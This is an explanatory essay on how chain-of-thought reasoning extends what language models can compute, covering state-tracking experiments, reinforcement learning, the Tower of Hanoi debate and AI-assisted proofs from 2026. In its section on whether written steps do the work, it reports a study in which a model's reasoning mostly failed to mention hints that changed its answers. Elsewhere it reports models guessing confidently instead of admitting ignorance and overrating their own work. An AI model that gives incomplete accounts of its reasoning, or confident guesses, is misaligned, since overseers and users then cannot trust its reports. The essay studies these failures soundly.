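It's faster to combine neighboring swaps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. A thousand swaps then take ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so some lists will be too long for it unless a much faster method exists.

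### What written steps make possible

Computer scientists have made this argument precise by comparing a transformer with a circuit of simple gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, each of which can take any number of inputs. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. A transformer that answers at once can't solve anything outside TC⁰ if its numbers have limited precision.

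NC¹ is a class of problems for which the number of layers may grow slowly with the input, as it does when one combines swaps in pairs. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, tracking five or more shuffled objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Most experts believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. If it is, no transformer can track five cups through lists of every length without writing anything down. For four cups or fewer, a shortcut of fixed depth exists.

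Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what written steps add. Their main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here n is the length of the input, t(n) is the number of written steps, and CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps. The left side means that such a transformer can imitate an ordinary computer (formally, a Turing machine) for t(n) steps. The right side means that it can't solve anything that would require the computer to use more memory than t(n) + log n, up to a constant factor. For different numbers of steps, they conclude:

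| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more: problems a computer can solve with about log n memory |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cups |
| Any polynomial, such as n² or n³ | Exactly what a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The five cups have only 120 possible orders, so one written order per swap is enough.

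These results assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. To show what written steps can do, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealized attention mechanism, which averages equally over the tokens it selects and ignores everything else, including the current token. They also slightly generalize how the network rescales its numbers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a related theorem for numbers of fixed precision, which is closer to practice. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The proof shows how:

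1. The network's information about each position in the text specifies the next gate and where its two inputs come from.
2. Attention fetches the values of those inputs, which are either in the question or already in the chain.
3. The rest of the network computes the gate's value and writes it as the next token.

The network can evaluate a circuit thousands of gates deep while computing only one gate at a time, because each value it writes becomes input for later gates. However, the theorem allows a different network for each input length, and the network's width has to grow with the logarithm of that length.

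Li and colleagues also explain why a very short chain hardly helps. If the network writes only log₂ n zeros and ones, there are n possible chains. A circuit of fixed depth could try all of them at once and keep the one the network would have written.

Theorists have since relaxed some of these assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), includes a 2026 proof that transformers with the kind of attention used in practice can simulate any Turing machine if they can write an unlimited number of steps.

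### What training finds

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such results to real trained models "a central challenge".

Li and colleagues trained small networks on rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, the networks mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing one number out of five. With written steps, shallow networks learned the task well. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the networks more information during training, the researchers also trained networks to output the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These networks did much worse, so reading the results back was important in itself.

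*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the task into snippets of code that shuffle variables and sometimes print their values. Transformers still failed, while some recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from token to token, did very well.

Much larger models also need written steps, even for surprisingly short problems. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Jeonghoon Lee (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B to combine two successive rearrangements of five items. The model got 3 of 100 cases right with no visible reasoning and 96 with written steps. The theorems can't explain the low score without visible reasoning, because they concern lists of unlimited length, and a network with dozens of layers should have room for two rearrangements. The model typically repeated the latest rearrangement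 as its answer. Training had apparently not taught it to combine the two without writing out the steps, even if some setting of its weights could do so.

Lee then tested leading models on documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. Each model had five documents of each length and could reason but not run code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five of the longest documents right. Two other models got four right, one got one, and four got none. Five documents is a small sample, and one of them happened to end with everyone back in their original room, but a model that gets all five right is tracking the swaps.

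Sonnet's chains had a median length of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is about 30 tokens per swap at every length, as expected if the model updates the state one swap at a time.

The experiment also tests the idea that models need a separate symbolic component. Lee, whose company develops such an add-on, had the models list the swaps and an ordinary program track them. The seven models tested this way at every document length solved every document, even though some had solved none of the longest ones alone. For Sonnet, the method was also 13 times faster and cost less than half as much. So the weaker models could read the swaps but couldn't keep track of them. A symbolic component is clearly useful here, but it can't be necessary, because the three best models did without one.

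### Notes that have no place to attach to

Writing things down doesn't help with every long task. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a row, such as repeated letter "a"s separated by commas, and measured how far each model could usually count exactly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

They also compared 77 models with reasoning turned on and off. The median difference in the models' limits was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Reasoning did help models track objects, and they could handle tasks several times as long.

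Dai and Fan argue that a written note helps only if the model can find the place in the input that it refers to. The model can do this for "After swap 412, the order is E B A D C" but not for "I have counted 412 so far," because the 412th "a" looks like all the others. A person would keep their place with a pencil mark or a finger, but the model can only write new text, not mark the old text. Copying the items out with numbers probably wouldn't solve this, because the two models that Dai and Fan asked to copy a row of identical items exactly also failed after a few hundred items. Deliberation built from quick steps therefore needs a way to connect stored results with the problem.

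### When errors accumulate

A common objection is that a long chain of quick steps is bound to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, then all n steps succeed with probability

pⁿ

If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 100 steps has no mistakes only about 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 almost never does. If the thinker checks each step and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls to 0.1%. A chain of 100 steps then ends up without errors about 90% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 about 37% of the time.

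The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every step is equally reliable, and probably neither is quite true. If errors cluster, for example because a model has misunderstood the task, some chains contain many errors and more chains contain none, so a perfect chain is more likely than the formula predicts. But a misunderstanding can also affect the check, which then fixes far fewer than nine errors in ten.

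In the cups puzzle, an uncorrected error affects everything after it. In one of Lee's tests, the add-on misread the 278th of 43,687 rearrangements, and the order was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end.

Qwen3.8-27B's results with written steps show how accuracy declines with length:

| Rearrangements | Every step right |
|---|---|
| 8, 16 or 32 | 200 of 200 |
| 64 | 23 of 25 |
| 128 | 6 of 8 |
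| 256 | 1 of 4 |

If the error rate per step had stayed the same beyond 64 rearrangements, the model should have got about 72% right at 256, because 0.92⁴ is about 0.72. It got one of four attempts right, so its steps may have become less reliable as the text grew longer, but four is too few to be sure.

Lee's add-on scores each possible rearrangement, and a small gap between the two best scores indicates uncertainty, much as in De Neys's model of intuition. Most of the add-on's errors occurred when the gap was small. In one set of 24 errors, the gap was below Lee's threshold every time. The add-on could then keep both candidates instead of choosing one, and the right order was always among the possibilities. However, this left the order uncertain at 74% or more of the positions in the long lists. A later error had a gap well above the threshold, so checking only the uncertain steps would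 have missed it.

The objection therefore shows that long chains need very reliable steps or good checking, but they are still possible, since several models got through 1,000 swaps.

### How reinforcement learning lengthens the chain

Few people write down every small step of their reasoning, so ordinary text gives a model limited practice at doing so. Reinforcement learning can teach the habit without any examples of it. In the method behind DeepSeek-R1, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares them:

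advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the cups puzzle. In two of them, it happens to write out the order after each swap and gets the answer right, for a reward of 1. In the other six, it guesses wrong and gets 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the two good attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes every token of the good attempts more likely, including the tokens that wrote out the order. Over many problems, training likewise makes checking a result or trying another method more common if it tends to lead to right answers. Unless the developer penalizes length, chains also grow longer because longer ones succeed more often.

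If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method thus depends on the model already succeeding some of the time, which raises the question of whether it adds any ability or only makes existing ones more reliable.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

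1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt or a few. With many attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. The researchers concluded that the training had made good reasoning chains more frequent but had mostly not created new ones, and that it had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all.

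Venhoff and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in the same year with a different method. They identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to steps such as checking a result or going back, then activated these patterns in a base model at the moments when a reasoning model would take those steps. This closed up to 91% of the gap between the two models on mathematics problems, while intervening at only 12% of the tokens and changing none of the weights. They argue that base models can already take these steps, and that reasoning models learn when to take them.

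Researchers at NVIDIA disagreed, also in 2025. They trained a small model by reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved, no matter how many attempts it was given. So the earlier results may describe short training better than they describe reinforcement learning in general.

The 2026 results on counting and tracking fit the view that models learn when to take steps they already know. Reasoning helps greatly on tasks that can be done through a series of notes, and typically doesn't help at all on other tasks. Leibo and colleagues' description of deliberation as a learned habit also fits this view.

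But learning when to take a step is a large part of learning to reason. Suppose a proof needs 20 good choices in a row and a base model makes each one half of the time. It will find the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per choice, the model will succeed more than a third of the time. The base model could already take every step, in the sense that anyone who knows the rules of chess can play every move of a brilliant game, but it also had to choose the right steps. Jane's logic course likewise helped her only because she thought of it at the right moment.

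### Whether the written steps do the work

A model might also write a chain of thought that plays no part in how it reaches its answer. The simplest test is to remove the chain. Doing this reduced Qwen's score from 96 to 3, so the model clearly needed to write something. But it might have needed only the extra passes through the network that come with writing, regardless of what it wrote.

Researchers can test that possibility by replacing the steps with meaningless text. Li and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wei and colleagues in which a model wrote only dots, as many as the problem seemed to need, and did no better than when it answered immediately. According to Li and colleagues' theory, the dots didn't help because they carry no intermediate result back to the first layer. Some newer models benefit from filler tokens, though far less than from real steps.

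Li and colleagues also cite studies in which worked examples improved models' answers even when the examples contained incorrect steps. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that only the content of the steps matters. The examples may mainly have shown the models what form an answer should take, leaving the models to fill in correct steps of their own.

The most direct test of whether a model uses its chain of thought is to change the chain before the model answers. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2023 by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes or rewording them. On some multiple-choice tasks the model often changed its answer, so it had been using the chain. On others it hardly ever did, and larger models tended to depend on the chain less. This makes sense if a model relies on the chain when a problem is too hard to solve at once, and otherwise may write it after it has in effect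 settled on an answer. Chain of thought can therefore be deliberate reasoning on some problems, even if on others it only reports an answer already reached.

Even when reasoning steps contribute to an answer, they may leave out part of what led to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions they gave to models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. Similarly, a person who has overheard an answer can write out a sound derivation of it without mentioning that they overheard it.

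### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Some experimental models store intermediate results as lists of internal numbers, called latent thoughts, and feed them back into the network in place of written tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a network that repeatedly runs its results through its layers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, with as many repetitions as the chain has steps.

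Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined what one such design learns. They trained a small three-layer network both to write out its steps and to use six latent thoughts instead. In the latent mode, training pushed the network's internal numbers just before the answer to match those from the written mode. The task was to multiply a running value by the next number, add 1, and keep only the remainder after division by 50. For the numbers 3, 7 and 4, the first result is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, and the second is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39.

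On problems of this length, the network used an intermediate step. The researchers could read the first result, 22 in this example, from the latent thoughts. When they prevented the network from using those thoughts and the markers around them to produce the answer, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Replacing the early latent thoughts with those from a problem with a different intermediate result also changed the answer. With three operations, both intermediate results appeared in the latent thoughts. With four or more, usually only the last one or two did, even though the network had six latent thoughts available.

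Liang and Pan trace this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 reduces the 50 possible values to 5, so much of the earlier history no longer matters, and a network often needs only the last few numbers. When they divided by a prime number instead, multiplication by anything except zero preserved every difference between earlier values, so the network needed the whole history. Its accuracy dropped, and the intermediate results became harder to read or disappeared.

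Swapping cups never erases a difference either, since one can always undo a swap. So by Liang and Pan's account, the cups should be a hard case for latent thoughts of this kind. Their network was tiny, and a larger one might do better. Written steps may have an advantage, though, because writing fixes a single order of the cups after each swap, and the next pass starts from that order instead of a blend of several possible ones.

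## Self-correction, effort and long tasks

Tracking shuffled cups takes about the same effort for every swap, so a model that has learned the method only has to repeat it. Most problems don't take a fixed amount of work, so someone who deliberates well has to notice when a first answer may be wrong and decide how much more thought to give it. Language models can err by thinking too little or too much, whereas people, according to the theory of default intervention, usually err by thinking too little.

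### When longer thinking helps

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained small language models to prefer one style of answer. They prepared 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and an analytical one, and cognitive scientists checked the results. The two kinds of answer were about equally long, at 82 and 84 tokens on average, so the models couldn't simply learn to write more or less. One version of each model learned to prefer the intuitive answers and another the analytical ones. The researchers then tested both on 13 collections of questions. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B under one of two training methods:

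| | Before training | Intuitive version | Analytical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7% | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 78.5% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |
| SIQA (common sense) | 71.1% | 72.2% | 67.9% |

The analytical style raised arithmetic scores but lowered common-sense scores. The intuitive style raised this model's common-sense scores by less than 1.5 points on every test, so the study is stronger evidence that analysis can hurt performance than that intuition improves it much.

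Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 models answer the same questions quickly and then slowly. Slow thinking helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but could lower scores in fields that depend mostly on knowledge. This is plausible, because nobody can work out the date of a battle, for example, by reasoning, and a model that keeps thinking about it has more chances to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

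Questions about other people's beliefs are a harder case, since they seem to need both common sense and careful steps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three tests of such questions. The reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts in every comparison on ToMBench, which covers many mental states, but worse in every comparison on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which includes deceptive characters and asks what one person thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. OpenAI's o3 became less accurate on HiToM as its effort setting rose, falling from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest.

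Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation makes models worse at complex social questions. However, where a model allowed it, they limited its output to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly about that long, so the model may sometimes have hit the limit before reaching an answer. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, but only 48.1% in its normal reasoning mode. The study shows that limiting thinking can help, but it's less clear that the models were reasoning badly.

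### Choosing how hard to think

A model could become much more accurate if it could identify which questions need more reasoning. On the hardest level of HiToM, Qwen3-32B answered 58 questions correctly both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it, and 39 only without it. It therefore got 107 right when it always reasoned and 97 when it never did. Choosing the better method for each question would have given 146, though some of that gain is probably luck.

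Ziabari and colleagues tried to capture this kind of gain by combining their intuitive and analytical models. For each question, they kept the answer from the model whose uncertainty about its next tokens was lower and steadier. The combination did better on nearly all the tests. However, both models had to answer each question before the researchers could compare them, so the method doesn't save any effort.

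Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a single small model to decide in advance. The model could answer a mathematics problem directly or think first, for as long as it needed. A correct answer earned a reward plus a bonus for economy. Direct answers earned the full bonus, and answers after thinking earned a fraction of it:

λ = exp(−αT / τ)

Here T is the number of tokens the model used, τ is the average number the original model had used on that problem, and α is 0.9 times the share of the original model's attempts that were right. If the new model uses exactly τ tokens, it receives 41% of the bonus on a problem the original model always solved (α = 0.9) and 91% on one the original model solved a tenth of the time (α = 0.09). Long thinking therefore reduces the bonus more on easy problems. During testing, the model had only the text of a problem from which to judge its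 difficulty.

The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts was right:

| | Original model | When2Think | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems (AIME 2024) | 46.0%, 14,195 tokens | 56.0%, 10,236 tokens | 58.0%, 8,473 tokens |
| School problems (GSM-Plus) | 79.4%, 590 tokens | 85.7%, 1,052 tokens | 85.4%, 1,358 tokens |

When2Think improved on the original model in both cases, using 27.9% fewer tokens on the competition problems and more on the school problems. Other researchers had trained DeepScaleR, shown in the last column, on the same problems without this bonus. It did about as well on the competition problems with even fewer tokens. Being able to answer directly seems to have helped mainly with easier questions. Without practice in choosing between the two modes, the model used 1,652 tokens on the school problems and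 did slightly better. So a model can learn to adjust its effort, but learning to reason more efficiently may matter as much as learning when to reason.

A model deciding whether to think again also needs some sign that its answer may be wrong. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate their own performance. The models' stated confidence was too high. Their ratings of how much effort a task had taken often predicted mistakes better than confidence did, especially on reasoning tasks. On tasks that mainly required recall, confidence and self-rated ability were better predictors. A model could give useful ratings just by having learned which kinds of question tend to be hard, and the researchers don't claim that the models were observing their own thinking.

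A model that recognizes its own ignorance can also decline to answer, and current models differ widely in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

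The low figures show that language models don't have to guess constantly. Both high figures were measured at maximum effort, so a lot of thinking doesn't prevent constant guessing. Training may be partly responsible. If a developer rewards only correct answers, a model is sometimes rewarded for guessing but never for saying "I don't know".

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models could fail completely when a puzzle became only a little harder. They tested the models on four puzzles, and most of the later argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

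To move n disks, the player first moves the top n − 1 to the middle peg, then moves the largest disk across, then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

Since one disk takes one move, this gives

M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, although the rules and the method stay the same.

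The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest, both scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks.

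Two other results seemed even more damaging. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they usually had plenty left. When the researchers included the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

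### Long answers and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. The paper objected that the experiments confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000. One model had written that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right.

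Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before this limit and suggested that models were stopping too early. But Shojaee and colleagues reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Stopping early might explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move near the beginning. The program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could have memorized the solution.

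Lawsen was right that the Apple team had tested impossible versions of another puzzle, River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. There is no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The team later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, and pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onward, even though three pairs can cross in only 11 moves.

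Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. So solution length was a poor guide to how difficult a puzzle was for the model.

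The same team tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, asking for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position before each request. The length of the answer could not explain failures this time, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, and had difficulty with as few as four disks. They often went back and forth between legal positions without getting closer to the goal.

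### Why accuracy falls so suddenly

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They again found sudden drops in performance, often of more than 50%. They think performance would decline gradually as puzzles grew if a model followed a method, but would collapse if it relied on familiar patterns.

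The Tower of Hanoi is a bad test of this idea. Each new disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of finishing without a mistake. Even a careful player with a small, constant error rate per move would therefore decline quickly as disks are added. A constant rate doesn't fully fit Apple's results, though. If a model solves five disks 95% of the time, the same error rate per move would let it solve eight disks about 66% of the time, which is much better than the models did.

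Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the steeper drop. They studied repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers, in which each step uses only a few tokens from a long text. They propose that the attention mechanism gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens. These small errors add up as the text grows, and the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can go. When q is 2, it becomes

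accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

Here c is the length of the task. If we choose the error rates so that a model solves five disks 95% of the time, the two explanations predict very different results for larger towers:

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Errors that add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |

The last column looks like a collapse, but the model follows the same method throughout. The numbers are illustrative, but Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on three models with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the eight tasks well and failed completely on one. The formula also explains why including the method in the prompt might not help, since the instructions don't make the attention mechanism more precise.

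Another of Apple's tests is also compatible with this explanation. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so some critics blamed the failures on unlucky picks. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it still collapsed at eight disks and did slightly worse than before. That change would not remove errors inside the network.

The sudden drop therefore shows that the model fails to catch its own mistakes, which is a real weakness in deliberation, although it can't show that the model isn't reasoning. A person solving the puzzle with a wooden tower would also lose concentration at some point in 255 moves, but would probably notice a large disk sitting on a small one.

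The fall in effort is harder to interpret. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) compares it with people giving up when a task overwhelms them. In a 1966 experiment by Kahneman and Jackson Beatty, people's pupils widened as they held more digits in memory, up to about six or seven, and then began to narrow. The article suggests that models also save resources when success is unlikely. That can be sensible, but it is of little use if the model then presents a wrong list of moves. The article proposes testing whether rest periods would restore models' performance but reports no such test, and there is no obvious reason why rest should help a network whose parameters don't change while it answers. The fall was much larger in o3-mini than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it probably depends on how developers trained each model.

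### Noticing a mistake

Models sometimes correct themselves. The Apple team found that in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought on moderately hard puzzles, wrong solutions usually came first and right ones later. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it often stuck with an early mistake until it ran out of tokens.

Phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" are not enough to show that a model is reconsidering. In an example from *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a model had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 18 disks, moving each disk as many times as the corresponding Fibonacci number. This is impossible because the first 18 Fibonacci numbers add up to 6,764, while 18 disks need at least 262,143 moves. The model had already recalled the formula for the minimum, 2ⁿ − 1, so one more calculation would have shown that the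 task was impossible. Instead, it supposed that the total was above the minimum, wrote "Wait, perhaps", and supposed the same thing again in nearly the same words.

Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that this happened less when researchers removed a model's previous work from the text it read. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

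Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used both lessons to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system works like this:

1. A program asks a language model for a single move, and gives it only the information that this move requires.
2. It discards replies with warning signs, such as a badly formatted answer, because these often contain other mistakes too.
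3. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. It makes that move and passes the new position to the next request.

If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is 99% reliable and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the whole solution would succeed about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises this to about 99%. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is one reason for throwing out suspicious replies.

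Fairly small models without a reasoning mode were good enough for this. They could usually choose the next move, and the program tracked the position and caught mistakes. But the researchers had decided in advance how to divide the task into steps, and many problems are hard because nobody knows how to divide them.

### Two proofs and some ordinary research

In late 2026, AI systems solved two problems of that harder kind. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*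 (November 2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that several independent checks confirmed it within a day.

The other problem is the invariant subspace problem. Spinning a globe leaves its axis in place, and the question is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must likewise map some smaller part of that space into itself. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, says that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.

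A proof checker finds mistakes before they can spread, so a proof of 17 million lines is less hopeless than Raju and Netrapalli's formula for repetitive tasks would imply.

Results on everyday research were much less impressive. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

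These were different models, since at least the counterexample came from one that Anthropic hadn't released, but the kind of task probably matters too. A faulty proof fails the checker and then has to be fixed. A mediocre analysis produces no error message, so its author has to notice that it could be better. Reinforcement learning mostly uses problems whose answers a program can check, so models get a lot of practice fixing work that fails a check and little practice recognizing when other work could be improved. If this is right, the models' weakness in research is more in recognizing that their work needs revision than in revising it.

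### Where the deliberation happens

The proofs also raise the question of who or what did the deliberating. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and Lean checked every step, so one could say that Claude only supplied quick suggestions, which Alpöge and Lean turned into reasoning.

People rely on outside help too. Someone who multiplies 27 by 14 on paper doesn't have to remember the 280, and may be unable to finish without the pencil. We still say that the person did the calculation, because the paper only stores what they write. It doesn't choose the next step or object to a wrong one. The other arrangements divide this work differently:

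| | Stores the results | Chooses the steps | Catches mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with pencil and paper | The paper | The person | The person |
| Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks | The program | The researchers divide the task, and the model picks each move | Voting |
| Riemann hypothesis | Text and Lean code | Alpöge and Claude | Lean, at least |
| Invariant subspace problem | Text | The model | The researchers and proof checkers, after the model found the argument |

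In the Tower of Hanoi, the deliberation belongs mainly to the system as a whole. Each request to the model involves at most one move, and the model doesn't need to remember the previous one. If a person did the model's job, seeing one position at a time and never learning what happened next, we wouldn't say that this person had planned a million moves.

A proof checker contributes less than the voting program does. It can reject a bad step, but it accepts every valid one, including endless true statements that don't help prove the theorem. Checking alone therefore can't explain how Claude found a proof. Similarly, a student whose teacher marks line 7 as wrong still has to work out why and find another approach.

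Alpöge's guidance is harder to separate from Claude's contribution, because choosing an approach is a large part of mathematical reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that the division of labor changed as they worked. It is reasonable to say that they deliberated together, as human coauthors do.

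The invariant subspace problem is the clearer case. If the report is accurate, the model produced an argument before the researchers and the proof checkers confirmed it, so their confirmation made the result trustworthy but could not have guided the search.
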